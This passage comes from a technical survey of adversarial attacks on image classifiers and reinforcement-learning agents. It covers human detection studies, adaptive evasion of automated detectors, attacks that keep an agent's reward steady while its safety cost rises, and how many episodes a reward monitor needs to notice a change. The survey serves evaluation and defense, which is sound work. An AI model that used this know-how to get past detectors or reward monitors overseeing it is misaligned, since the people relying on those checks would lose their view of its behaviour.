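| cAdv | Recolouring | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolouring | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% |

Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that people notice an attack, since the study may have been too small. Here the evidence that people notice is the size of the gaps, the smallest of which is more than five times the tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues chose a victim model trained to resist small perturbations, so the attacks may have needed cruder, more noticeable changes than they would against an ordinary model.

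Participants in the AdvPP experiment also rated genuine pictures lower than participants in the other experiments did, apparently because the subtle alterations made them suspicious of every picture. A study therefore needs the same people to rate both genuine and altered pictures in the same session. Comparing the AdvPP rating of −0.52 with the genuine rating from another experiment would overstate how visible the attack was.

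Automatic measures often disagreed with the participants. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures of image quality and variety into one score, Natural Color Fool ranked first, although people found it the easiest to spot. The researchers also compared 15 metrics with the human ratings picture by picture. Even the most consistent metric, TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that can interpret images, gave the AdvPP pictures an average rating of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people gave them −0.52.

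### What a detection rate depends on

Other studies report the share of altered pictures that people detect. Three experiments show that these percentages are hard to compare.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people to find out how visible the usual budgets are. Participants first saw two example pairs of clean and altered pictures, one at an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 and the other at 1/255. They then judged ten photographs of birds in five versions each (clean, and altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255), one picture at a time. They almost always missed the smallest changes, but flagged most of the pictures altered at 4/255 and more than 80% of those altered at 8/255.

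*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Participants labelled 50 pictures, half of them perturbed, as "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the perturbed pictures at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested an adversarial patch, which changes only one region of a picture. Their method puts the patch where the model is easy to mislead and where texture hides changes from people. In their study, 28 people with backgrounds in machine learning viewed 20 pairs of pictures, each with a clean and an altered version side by side. Participants could answer that the left picture, the right picture, both or neither looked adversarial. They identified the altered picture in 4.2% of pairs for the new method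 and in 94.5% for an older method whose changes were limited to 16/255.

| Study | Display | Altered pictures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | One at a time, five versions of each | Over 80% at 8/255 | Shown in a graph, without a figure |
| Zhao and colleagues | One at a time | 27.4% at 8/255; 42% at 16/255 | 6.9% at 8/255; 2% at 16/255 |
| Dutta and Zhang | Clean and altered side by side | 4.2% (new patch); 94.5% (older method) | No pairs of two clean pictures reported |

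At the same infinity-norm budget of 8/255, people detected more than 80% of altered pictures in one study and 27.4% in another. Some of this gap would probably remain under identical test conditions, because the studies used different attacks and photographs, and changes with the same infinity-norm can differ in visibility. But the test conditions also differed in ways that should have affected detection.

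Priming is anything that prepares people to look for a change. All three studies told participants to look for alterations. Redgrave and Czajka also taught theirs what perturbations look like, and altered 40 of the 50 pictures, so someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have been right 80% of the time. A low detection rate under these conditions is good evidence of stealth, because people who aren't looking for tampering should notice even less, but a high rate doesn't show that an unsuspecting person would notice anything.

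The studies also differed in how they displayed the pictures. Dutta and Zhang put the original beside the altered version, which makes 4.2% more impressive than it would be for pictures shown alone. Redgrave and Czajka showed single pictures, but each bird appeared five times, once unaltered, so participants could compare each picture with their memory of earlier ones. None of the three studies varied only the display or only the instructions, so their results do not show how much either contributed.

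False alarms change the meaning of a detection rate even more. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of the altered pictures pass a human check at 16/255. But their participants flagged only 2% of the clean pictures, so they were very cautious about answering "perturbed". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates this caution from the ability to see a difference. It measures the ability as

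*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Someone who guesses has a *d*′ of 0. The figures from Zhao and colleagues give about 1.85 at 16/255 and 0.88 at 8/255. A person with the same ability who leaned towards neither answer would judge about 82% of the pictures correctly at the larger budget and 67% at the smaller one. This estimate is rough, since it applies a simple model to averages over groups of people. Still, it suggests that participants missed so many altered pictures at 16/255 mainly because they were reluctant to raise an alarm. Most of those pictures did not look clean to them in the sense that a guess would have done as well.

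The false alarm rate for the invisible patch is unknown. The 4.2% detection rate is almost the same as the 4.1% of identical pairs that participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study called different, so the detections could all be mistakes. Confirming this would require showing participants pairs of clean pictures in the same experiment. The answer "both look clean" also let participants who were unsure avoid choosing a picture. If they had been forced to choose left or right, guessing would have produced a score of 50%, and any real ability to see the patch would have raised the score above that.

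Because the difference is very large, twenty-eight people are enough to show that the new patch is harder to see than the older one, but too few to establish that nobody sees it. People trained in machine learning may also look at pictures differently from others.

A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues ranks four attacks by visibility, but it doesn't show how often people would notice any of them outside the experiment. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, all perturbed with an infinity-norm budget of 16/255. They were told, falsely, that exactly half were perturbed, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half the pictures, the four rates must average 50%, however visible the attacks are. The differences between the rates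 do confirm that changes with the same infinity-norm budget can differ greatly in visibility.

### Screens that a game-playing agent sees

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly borrowed their measures of visibility from image research. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) used LPIPS to compare attacks on agents that play Atari games from the screen image. Under its definition, an attack must keep the LPIPS distance between the normal and the altered screen within a limit ε in every state, and must reduce the agent's expected return below a fraction δ of its normal value.

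One attack in the comparison uses the agent's own network to compute a perturbation for each screen. The alternatives are six simple changes that need no knowledge of the agent: adjusting brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating, shifting, tilting the perspective and adding compression artefacts. Across five games, the simple change had a smaller LPIPS distance than the computed perturbation in 27 of 30 cases. The exceptions were blurring in two games and compression artefacts in one.

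The simple changes often did as much damage as the computed perturbation, or more. In the game James Bond, adjusting brightness and contrast removed 91% of the agent's score above the game's minimum, with an LPIPS distance of 0.011, while the computed perturbation removed 45%, with a distance of 0.262. Korkmaz concludes that a norm is a poor measure of imperceptibility in attacks on agents too.

Korkmaz describes the simple changes as visually imperceptible but did not test them on people. The brightness adjustment in James Bond multiplies each pixel value by 0.9 and adds 20, so a black pixel rises by 20 levels. In a study by Sen and colleagues, the median participant noticed a change to the whole panda photograph at 9.5 levels. Game screens differ from photographs, but someone comparing the original and adjusted screens side by side might well see the difference, while someone who had never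 seen the game would have no reason to think its colours were wrong.

The evidence that LPIPS matches human judgement also comes from still photographs, whereas games are moving images with flat colours and hard edges. Noise that changes from frame to frame might flicker, unlike a constant tilt, even if both had the same LPIPS distance on every frame. Researchers have to show people an attacked agent in motion to find out what they notice, as Franzmeyer and colleagues did with ten people and a set of control tasks.

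## Inputs that an automated detector does not flag

Stealth against an automated detector needs its own definition because a detector can sometimes find changes that people can barely see. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to an image classifier and trained it to tell altered pictures from genuine ones, which worked "surprisingly well" on perturbations that were almost invisible to people. An attack is stealthy against a named detector if the detector, at a stated false alarm rate, flags the altered inputs or actions no more often than normal ones, or at most a stated margin more often.

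The detectors in this section judge one input or action at a time, unlike those that accumulate evidence over many steps.

### From a score to an alarm

A detector computes an anomaly score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in what they score. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examines ten of them. One compares the classifier's internal response to a picture with its responses to training pictures with the same label, and flags the picture if the match is poor. Another runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flags the picture if the answers vary too much.

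*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a second network, the "verifier", to check the classifier. The classifier chooses a label, and the verifier estimates how probable that label is. The anomaly score is 1 minus this probability. If the classifier chooses "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9.

The developer needs only clean inputs to set the threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each label, at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean pictures given that label. If the classifier labels 1,000 clean pictures "cat", about 50 of them score above the threshold, a false alarm rate of 5%. On new clean pictures, the rate averaged between 5.1% and 5.6%, depending on the dataset. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

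The false alarm rate stays at its chosen value only while normal inputs resemble those the developer used to set the threshold. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) set a similar threshold for whole batches of inputs in *USAD*, and point out that harmless changes in the data can also trigger an alarm. A camera that moves from a sunny road to a foggy one could cause many false alarms, and raising the threshold to stop them also makes attacks harder to detect.

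### Detection rate, F1 and ROC area

A detector's detection rate changes with its threshold. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate so that detectors can be compared.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct, an average that is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

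Here "caught" and "missed" count attacked inputs. A low F1 seems to indicate a stealthy attack, but F1 also depends on how many of the inputs the attacker altered. Suppose a detector catches 60% of attacked inputs and flags 5% of normal ones, and a researcher tests it on 10,000 inputs:

| Attacked inputs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 495 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 450 | 0.59 |
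| 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0.75 |

In every row, the detector and the attack are the same, and each attacked input has a 60% chance of setting off an alarm. F1 quadruples only because the mixture of inputs changes. A useless detector that flags everything would score 0.67 when 5,000 of the 10,000 inputs are attacked and 1 when all of them are. An F1 score therefore means little unless the paper gives the share of attacked inputs.

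The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this problem. It plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold, and neither rate depends on the mixture of attacked and normal inputs. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 6 and two attacked inputs score 4 and 7, the attacked input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random has an expected area of 0.5, and one that scores every attacked input above every normal input has an area of 1.

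The area under the ROC curve summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, including many that no developer would use. A detector could have a fairly high area mostly because it performs well at false alarm rates of 30% or more, and still miss nearly every attack at a false alarm rate of 5%.

### Two measurements on agents

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether detectors flag the screens that an attacker shows to a game-playing agent. Their attack, AAT, uses a neural network that chooses each perturbation in light of earlier screens and perturbations. They gave two detectors 1,000 attacked screens from each of nine attacks. EPS-AD measures how far a screen departs from natural examples, and Layer Regression looks for the uneven way in which perturbations affect the layers of a neural network. The table gives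 the detection rates for six of the attacks:

| Attack | EPS-AD, Pong | EPS-AD, Seaquest | EPS-AD, Qbert | Layer Regression, Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83% | 87% | 79% | 77% |
| PA-AD | 52% | 66% | 59% | 64% |
| TSGE | 53% | 57% | 48% | 39% |
| PIA | 44% | 49% | 44% | 41% |
| AdvRL-GAN | 43% | 65% | 56% | 34% |
| AAT | 45% | 43% | 47% | 35% |

FGSM, the oldest of these methods, computes each perturbation from the current screen alone, and both detectors catch it easily. AAT is among the hardest to detect, but it is clearly the hardest only in Seaquest. With 1,000 screens per attack, chance alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points. In Pong, the differences between AAT and AdvRL-GAN with either detector, and between AAT and PIA with EPS-AD, are small enough to be due to chance.

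He and colleagues conclude that AAT evades detection effectively. However, they report no false alarm rate beside these figures, so the table supports a comparison between attacks better than it supports that conclusion. If EPS-AD flags 5% of normal Pong screens, a rate of 45% means it flags attacked screens nine times as often, and AAT is far from stealthy. If it flags 45% of normal screens, AAT is undetectable by this test.

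The ranking also depends on the detector. In Pong, EPS-AD detects PA-AD and TSGE at about the same rate, while Layer Regression detects 64% of one and 39% of the other. So an attack's stealth against one detector is weak evidence of its stealth against another.

A low detection rate helps an attacker only if the altered screens also harm the agent's performance. He and colleagues measured this damage separately. One Pong agent's average score fell from 19.83 without an attack to −12.44 under AdvRL-GAN and −20.96 under AAT when the attacker had full access to the agent. AAT did more damage to that agent at about the same detection rate.

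The detector of abnormal actions in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* predicts from the state how likely each action is, and flags actions that do not fit the prediction. The victims were teams of agents in eight environments, including simulated battles, football and navigation. The paper's own attack, AdapAM, selects one agent at each step and perturbs its observation so that it takes a harmful action. The table sets the size of the perturbations beside the detector's F1 score. The averages cover all eight environments, and the last column covers a battle with a team of 27 agents:

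| Attack | What the attacker alters | Infinity-norm, average | F1, average | F1, 27 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdapAM | Observation of one agent, chosen at each step | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| AMCA | Observations of agents chosen by a search | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Fixed-agent attack | Observation of the same agent throughout | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| AMI | Actions of the same agent throughout | None | 0.74 | 0.65 |
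| MASafe | Observations of all agents, at random | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

AdapAM has the smallest perturbations and the lowest detector F1 in every environment. Among the other attacks, smaller perturbations do not always come with a lower F1. In all eight environments, the fixed-agent attack has smaller perturbations than AMCA but a higher F1. This is likely because the detector uses the agent's actions, and a small perturbation to an observation can cause an unusual action while a large one may lead to an action that looks normal.

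The F1 scores are harder to interpret than the distances, because the paper does not state the share of attacked inputs or the detector's threshold. Suppose the detector judges each agent separately. AdapAM alters the observation of one of the 27 agents at each step, and MASafe alters all 27. The detector from the worked example, which catches 60% of attacks and flags 5% of normal inputs, would have an F1 score of 0.41 against AdapAM and 0.75 against MASafe, even though each attacked agent is equally easy to detect. The reported scores, 0.36 and 0.91, are further apart, but the number of attacked agents could explain part of the gap. The comparison with the fixed-agent attack is fairer, because both attacks alter one agent at a time.

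### Attackers who know about the detector

AAT and AdapAM learned to do damage with small perturbations, but their training did not account for the detectors later used to evaluate them. Carlini and Wagner show why this matters by testing ten detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An unaware attacker tries only to fool the classifier, while an adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and looks for an input that also gets a normal anomaly score.

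Six of the ten detectors did much worse than earlier work had suggested, even when the attacker used a strong method without knowing about the detector. The adaptive attacker evaded all ten. One detector recognised altered pictures of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy when the attacker was unaware of it. The adaptive attack succeeded every time against this detector, with perturbations only about 10% larger in the 2-norm than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

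A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a detector is sound. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector that switches off random parts of the classifier, it still caught 60% of the altered pictures. They found that their search method was poorly suited to the detector's score, so they changed the method and succeeded 98% of the time. This was the only detector they did not consider completely broken, because evading it on small colour photographs took perturbations about five times as large, though still invisible to people.

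Detectors are still tested on attacks that ignore them, but the better papers now also include attacks that take the detector into account. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on one kind of attack still worked well on four others, and then tests it against such attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one classifier to another, also uses them in its final evaluation.

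In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported attacks on four standard detectors across three image datasets. Each attack was designed for the detector it targeted and had an infinity-norm budget of 8/255. The detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the successful attacks. Their ROC areas ranged from 0.006 to 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they usually scored the attacked images as more normal than genuine ones. A developer could respond by flagging images that score as too normal, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an ordinary score instead.

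Their own verifier did much better, because they trained it on attacks designed to evade it. When they removed that training in one experiment, the share of missed attacks rose from 54% to almost 100%. The table gives its results on the three datasets, for an infinity-norm attack of the kind used in training and for a 2-norm attack that was new to it:

| Dataset | Attack | ROC area | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
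|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Infinity-norm | 0.79 | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm | 0.65 | 2.7% |
| SVHN | Infinity-norm | 0.81 | 42% |
| SVHN | 2-norm | 0.72 | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | Infinity-norm | 0.80 | 47% |
| STL-10 | 2-norm | 0.88 | 62% |

At the threshold a developer would use, the verifier flagged the 2-norm attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN less often than it flagged clean pictures, so it had no ability to catch them. Someone who read only the ROC areas of 0.65 and 0.72 would think that it could detect these attacks to some extent.

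### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered picture has at most a factor-of-two advantage, in the size of the perturbation, over labelling it correctly. Detection seems easier because the detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system, which either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is robust for a picture *x* within distance ε if it labels *x* correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or still gives the correct label. From such a system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust within ε/2. Given a picture *x*′ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from *x*, it works as follows:

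1. Run the system on *x*′. If the system gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects *x*′, search all pictures within ε/2 of *x*′ for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that picture.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture *x* is within ε/2 of *x*′ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different picture, but that picture is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, so the system must have labelled it correctly. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

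The search in step 2 could take impossibly long for a real neural network, so the construction is a poor way to build a classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. The results reported for one detector implied 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a 2-norm distance of 2.9. If that were true, a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45 would also exist, but the best classifier known at the time reached 30%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. A simpler explanation than an unnoticed breakthrough, which remains possible, is that most of these detectors had been tested only against attackers unaware of them.

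The 2026 verifier passes this check. Tramèr's method subtracts the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For the infinity-norm attack on CIFAR-10, this gives 100 − 5.6 − 57.2 − 7.0, or about 30% robust accuracy at 8/255. The implied classifier would have at least 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best classifier of 2021.

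The theorem holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which the proof relies on to add the two halves of ε. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not satisfy this inequality. The theorem also does not cover changes larger than ε, which a detector may catch easily.

Tramèr's result makes a low detection rate unsurprising for attacks within a budget. Until classifiers become much more robust, a well-informed attacker can expect to find small perturbations that any given detector misses. A low rate shows only that one detector, at one threshold, fails against one attack. If the attacker was unaware of the detector, as with AAT and AdapAM, the detector would probably do even worse against an attacker who adapts to it. The developer can also adapt by training a new detector on the known attack, and the old detection rate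 does not predict which side would then succeed.

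## Keeping the agent's reward from falling

Many people who run an automated system check whether it is doing its job but never look at its inputs. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the usual measure of performance is the return. An attack has reward stealth if it does not lower the agent's expected return, or lowers it by no more than a stated tolerance.

Liu and colleagues defined this property for agents that must also keep a safety cost within a limit. Write *J*ᵣ(π) for the expected return of a policy π and *J*c(π) for its expected total safety cost. If π′ stands for the agent's behaviour when an attacker falsifies its observations, two differences describe the attack:

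- Effectiveness is *J*c(π′) − *J*c(π), the rise in expected safety cost. The attack is effective if this is above zero.
- Reward stealth is *J*ᵣ(π′) − *J*ᵣ(π), the change in expected return. The attack is stealthy if this is zero or more.

One attack can meet both conditions because they concern different signals. The first is easy to meet because any rise in cost counts, even one that leaves the agent well within its safety limit.

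### Why a higher reward can mean less safety

Suppose a delivery robot has four possible policies and a safety limit of 5:

| Policy | Expected return | Expected safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly | 400 | 0 |
| Drive just below the speed limit | 500 | 4 |
| Speed | 600 | 90 |
| Swerve from side to side | 200 | 80 |

The best policy within the limit earns 500. Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more than the best safe policy, so speeding is tempting here. Every tempting policy breaks the safety limit, because no policy within the limit earns more than the best safe one. Some unsafe policies, such as the swerving robot's, are not tempting.

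If an agent follows the best safe policy, anything that raises its return must also make it unsafe. An attacker can therefore ignore the safety constraint and only try to raise the return. Liu and colleagues prove that such an attack is both stealthy and effective, provided the perturbation budget is large enough for the attacker to raise the return. An attack that meets this condition is already stealthy, because the agent's reward doesn't fall, so the proof adds only that the agent becomes unsafe.

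The argument fails if no policy is tempting. With a safety limit of 100, for example, no amount of speeding would exceed the limit, so the robot could raise its return without becoming unsafe. The argument also fails if the agent's policy is not yet the best safe one, and trained agents seldom have the best safe policy. In one experiment, the reward-raising attack increased the return of an agent trained to resist attacks from 505.8 to 549.1, while its safety cost rose only from 0 to 0.02. An ordinary agent earned 560.9 on the same task without an attack, so a safe policy could still reach 549.1.

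### Six simulated tasks

The experiments used three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") on two tasks. The Run task, used in the earlier car example, is a fast run between two boundaries under a speed limit. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for moving fast along a circle and incurs a cost if it leaves a strip narrower than the circle. The robot can therefore earn more reward by speeding in the Run task and by leaving the strip in the Circle task.

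The attacker has access to the agent's policy and to a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. At every step, the attacker searches within the budget for the false observation that makes the policy choose the action with the highest estimate. The attacked agents were trained with a penalty for safety violations and a cost limit of 5. Each figure below is an average over 50 episodes for each of five trained agents. The middle column shows the change in return divided by the standard deviation of the return without an attack.

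| Task | Return, normal | Return, attacked | Change in standard deviations | Safety cost, normal | Safety cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.9 | 625.1 | +59 | 0.2 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346.1 | 359.0 | +4.8 | 0.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703.1 | 714.4 | +2.9 | 1.3 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 446.8 | 296.2 | −15 | 1.3 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.9 | 121.9 | −11 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 186.7 | 232.4 | +1.6 | 4.5 | 80.6 |

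The attack was effective in all six tasks but met the paper's own test for stealth in only four. The return fell by a third in Car-Circle and by 83% in Drone-Circle. Liu and colleagues write that the attack maintains or increases the reward well, which is true only of the other four tasks.

A perfect version of an attack designed to raise the return could never lower it, because the attacker can always leave the observation unchanged. The two drops in return must therefore come from approximations in the real attack. The network's estimates may be wrong in situations that the agent rarely met in training, the search may find a poor solution, and the estimates discount later rewards while the reported returns appear to count them in full. The experiments do not separate these causes, but they do show that the Circle task itself did not cause the failure in Car-Circle. Against agents trained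 with another method, FOCOPS, the same attack raised the return in that task from 304.2 to 383.0 and the safety cost from 0 to 48.9.

Crashes may explain part of the collapse in Drone-Circle. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different attack on an agent that Liu and colleagues had released for this task. As the budget grew, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Ending an episode early cuts off both the reward and the safety cost, so the total cost per episode fell in this experiment even though violations per step became more frequent.

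Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that maximises the safety cost directly. The average return fell in every environment except Car-Run. In Ant-Circle it fell from 186.7 to 185.9, which could easily be chance, since returns there had a standard deviation of about 29. If the fall is real, even one this small counts as a failure under the strict definition. A definition based on expected returns needs to allow for error in estimating them from experiments.

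### When a rise is suspicious

The definition above is one-sided, because a rise in return of any size passes. A two-sided definition would also limit the rise:

|*J*ᵣ(π′) − *J*ᵣ(π)| ≤ η

Liu and colleagues defend the one-sided version because engineers usually set a minimum level of performance and have no clear idea of what would be too good. If a self-driving car fails to arrive on time, engineers suspect a fault, but an early arrival may not worry anyone. Liu and colleagues add that an attack with two-sided stealth would be harder to find, and leave the question for later work.

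A monitor with a record of normal episodes can use it to set an upper threshold, just as it sets a lower one. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, designed tests for falling rewards and note that small modifications would let the tests detect any change. In the Car-Run attack, the car earned more reward by driving dangerously fast, and almost any upper threshold set this way would catch the attack after one episode. In Ant-Circle, the reward rose by only 1.6 standard deviations, so a monitor might need several episodes to confirm the rise.

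An upper threshold on returns could cause false alarms, because returns also rise for harmless reasons, such as light traffic or a newly serviced motor. Whether the threshold is still worthwhile depends on how the task rewards risk. If the quickest way to earn more reward is to break a safety rule, an unexpected improvement should be checked.

A two-sided definition is stricter than a one-sided definition only if both have the same tolerance. With η = 5, an attack that lowers the return by 3 points passes the two-sided test but fails the original one-sided test, which allows no fall.

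Both definitions compare averages, but a monitor checks individual episodes. In Ant-Run, the attack raised the average return from 703.1 to 714.4 but also raised its standard deviation from 3.8 to 26.4. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever an episode's return is lower than that of 95% of normal episodes. If returns follow a bell curve, that threshold is about 696.8, and about 25% of attacked episodes would fall below it, five times the false alarm rate. The attack therefore meets the definition of stealth, but a monitor that looks only for low returns would soon detect it. This calculation is rough because the reported standard deviations mix the variation between episodes with the variation between five trained agents.

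### A tolerated loss

Zhu and colleagues write the tolerance into the definition. An attack is stealthy if

*J*ᵣ(π) − *J*ᵣ(π′) ≤ η

where η is the largest loss that an observer watching the reward would accept. Setting η to zero gives back the strict version, and that is the value they use in their experiments.

In one of these experiments, six agents jointly control two robotic hands that must turn two objects. The safety cost is the number of steps at which one finger moves outside its permitted range. The attacker perturbs the observations of some of the agents, chosen at random. The attack method, MinMax, searches for actions that stay dangerous even if the other agents try to compensate. The table compares random noise with the version of MinMax that maximises the safety cost. Both perturbations have the same maximum size and are applied to the observations of three of the six agents.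 Each row is a different training method for the victims.

| Training method | Normal: return | Normal: cost | MinMax: return | MinMax: cost | Random noise: return | Random noise: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 66.1 | 537.6 | 129.8 | 497.4 | 128.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 0.0 | 626.6 | 21.4 | 597.4 | 0.0 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 7.2 | 634.9 | 26.3 | 609.7 | 8.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 26.9 | 552.4 | 46.8 | 501.9 | 46.9 |

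If no loss of return is tolerated, MinMax counts as stealthy against all four kinds of victim and random noise against none. With a tolerance of 10%, random noise also counts as stealthy against all four, since its largest loss is 7.5%. Against two of them, it also raises the safety cost as much as MinMax does. MinMax's advantage against those two therefore depends entirely on an observer who would react to a 5% to 8% loss. Such a loss would not be obvious at once, because the return varied a great deal between episodes (under MinMax, its standard deviation was 37 to 67 points).

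A separate statistical test in the same paper checks whether the return under MinMax is at most 5% lower than under a rival attack. This can show that MinMax is about as stealthy as its rival, but evidence of reward stealth requires a comparison with the return when there is no attack.

The tolerance also determines whether the attacks by Fan and colleagues pass the test. Their attacker learns from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and does not use the victim's policy while preparing a perturbation. On a simulated driving task, the normal return was 256.5, and under attack it was 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 at three increasing budgets. The average safety cost, which here counts only steps on which the car is speeding, rose from 0.01 to 11.93 at the largest budget. All three attacks fail the strict test, two of them by less than 1%, but pass with a tolerance of 5%.

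Fan and colleagues conclude that the task reward can mask deteriorating safety. The driving result is much better evidence for this than the second result they cite, from a drone task. The drone's return rose from 829.0 to 963.9 as the budget grew, while its safety cost rose from 8.68 to 256.14. But the drone earned 1,137 without an attack, so even at the largest budget its return was 15% below normal, and an observer who knew the normal level would have seen a loss.

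### How many episodes a monitor needs

A tolerance is arbitrary unless it reflects what somebody could notice. The simplest monitor records the return of *N* episodes, averages them, and raises an alarm if the average is too low. Let σ be the standard deviation of the return and *D* the fall that the attack causes. With a false alarm rate of 5%, Greenberg and Mannor's formula for a test of this kind gives a detection rate of approximately

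Φ(*D*√*N*/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. If *D* is zero, the detection rate is 5%, the same as the false alarm rate. To detect the fall 90% of the time, the expression in brackets must reach 1.28, which takes

*N* ≈ 8.56 × (σ/*D*)²

episodes. A fall of one standard deviation takes nine episodes, and a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 857. Halving the fall quadruples the number of episodes.

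Applied to the normal returns that Liu and colleagues report, the formula gives very different answers for the six tasks:

| Task | Standard deviation, as a share of the return | Episodes to notice a 5% fall | Episodes to notice a 1% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Ant-Run | 0.5% | 1 | 3 |
| Drone-Run | 0.8% | 1 | 6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.2% | 2 | 42 |
| Drone-Circle | 7.6% | 20 | 494 |
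| Ant-Circle | 15.3% | 81 | 2,017 |

A 5% drop in return would be obvious after one run of the car but could go unnoticed for dozens of episodes of Ant-Circle. The same percentage therefore represents very different degrees of stealth in different tasks. For the robotic hands, the random noise reduced the MACPO agents' return by 5.5%. Detecting that drop would take about 32 episodes if the agents' normal returns vary as much as their returns under attack.

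The same formula can also give the tolerance η for a particular observer. Suppose an observer checks ten episodes of Ant-Circle. A fall in reward of 26.5 points, or 14%, would trigger an alarm 90% of the time, so it is not stealthy. A fall of 3.3 points, just under 2%, would raise the alarm rate only from 5% to 10%. If a researcher counts an attack as stealthy when it adds at most 5 percentage points to the alarm rate, then η should be 3.3 points for this observer. Falls between the two values would trigger an alarm between 10% and 90% of the time.

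These numbers depend on three assumptions. The first is that the monitor knows the normal average and spread, which it has to learn from earlier episodes. Greenberg and Mannor found 300 episodes sufficient for reasonable results on a simulated running robot. The second is that the attack leaves the spread unchanged, which was not true in Ant-Run. The third is that the monitor checks only once, after *N* episodes. A monitor that checks after every episode has more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold.

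Adding up the rewards of a whole episode also discards information. Suppose the rewards in the two halves of an episode are independent, with standard deviations of 1 in the first half and 10 in the second, and an attack lowers each by 1 point. The total falls by 2 points against a standard deviation of about 10, and a monitor needs 217 episodes to detect the fall 90% of the time. If the monitor gives the steadier first half 100 times the weight of the second, it needs only nine episodes.

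Greenberg and Mannor built their main test on this principle. The test gives more weight to steps where the reward normally varies little, and accounts for how rewards at different steps move together. They tried it on simulated robots after changing the environment, without any attacker. In a pendulum-balancing task, they tripled the penalty for using the motor. A test on the average reward never detected the change, while their weighted tests always did, usually within a few episodes.

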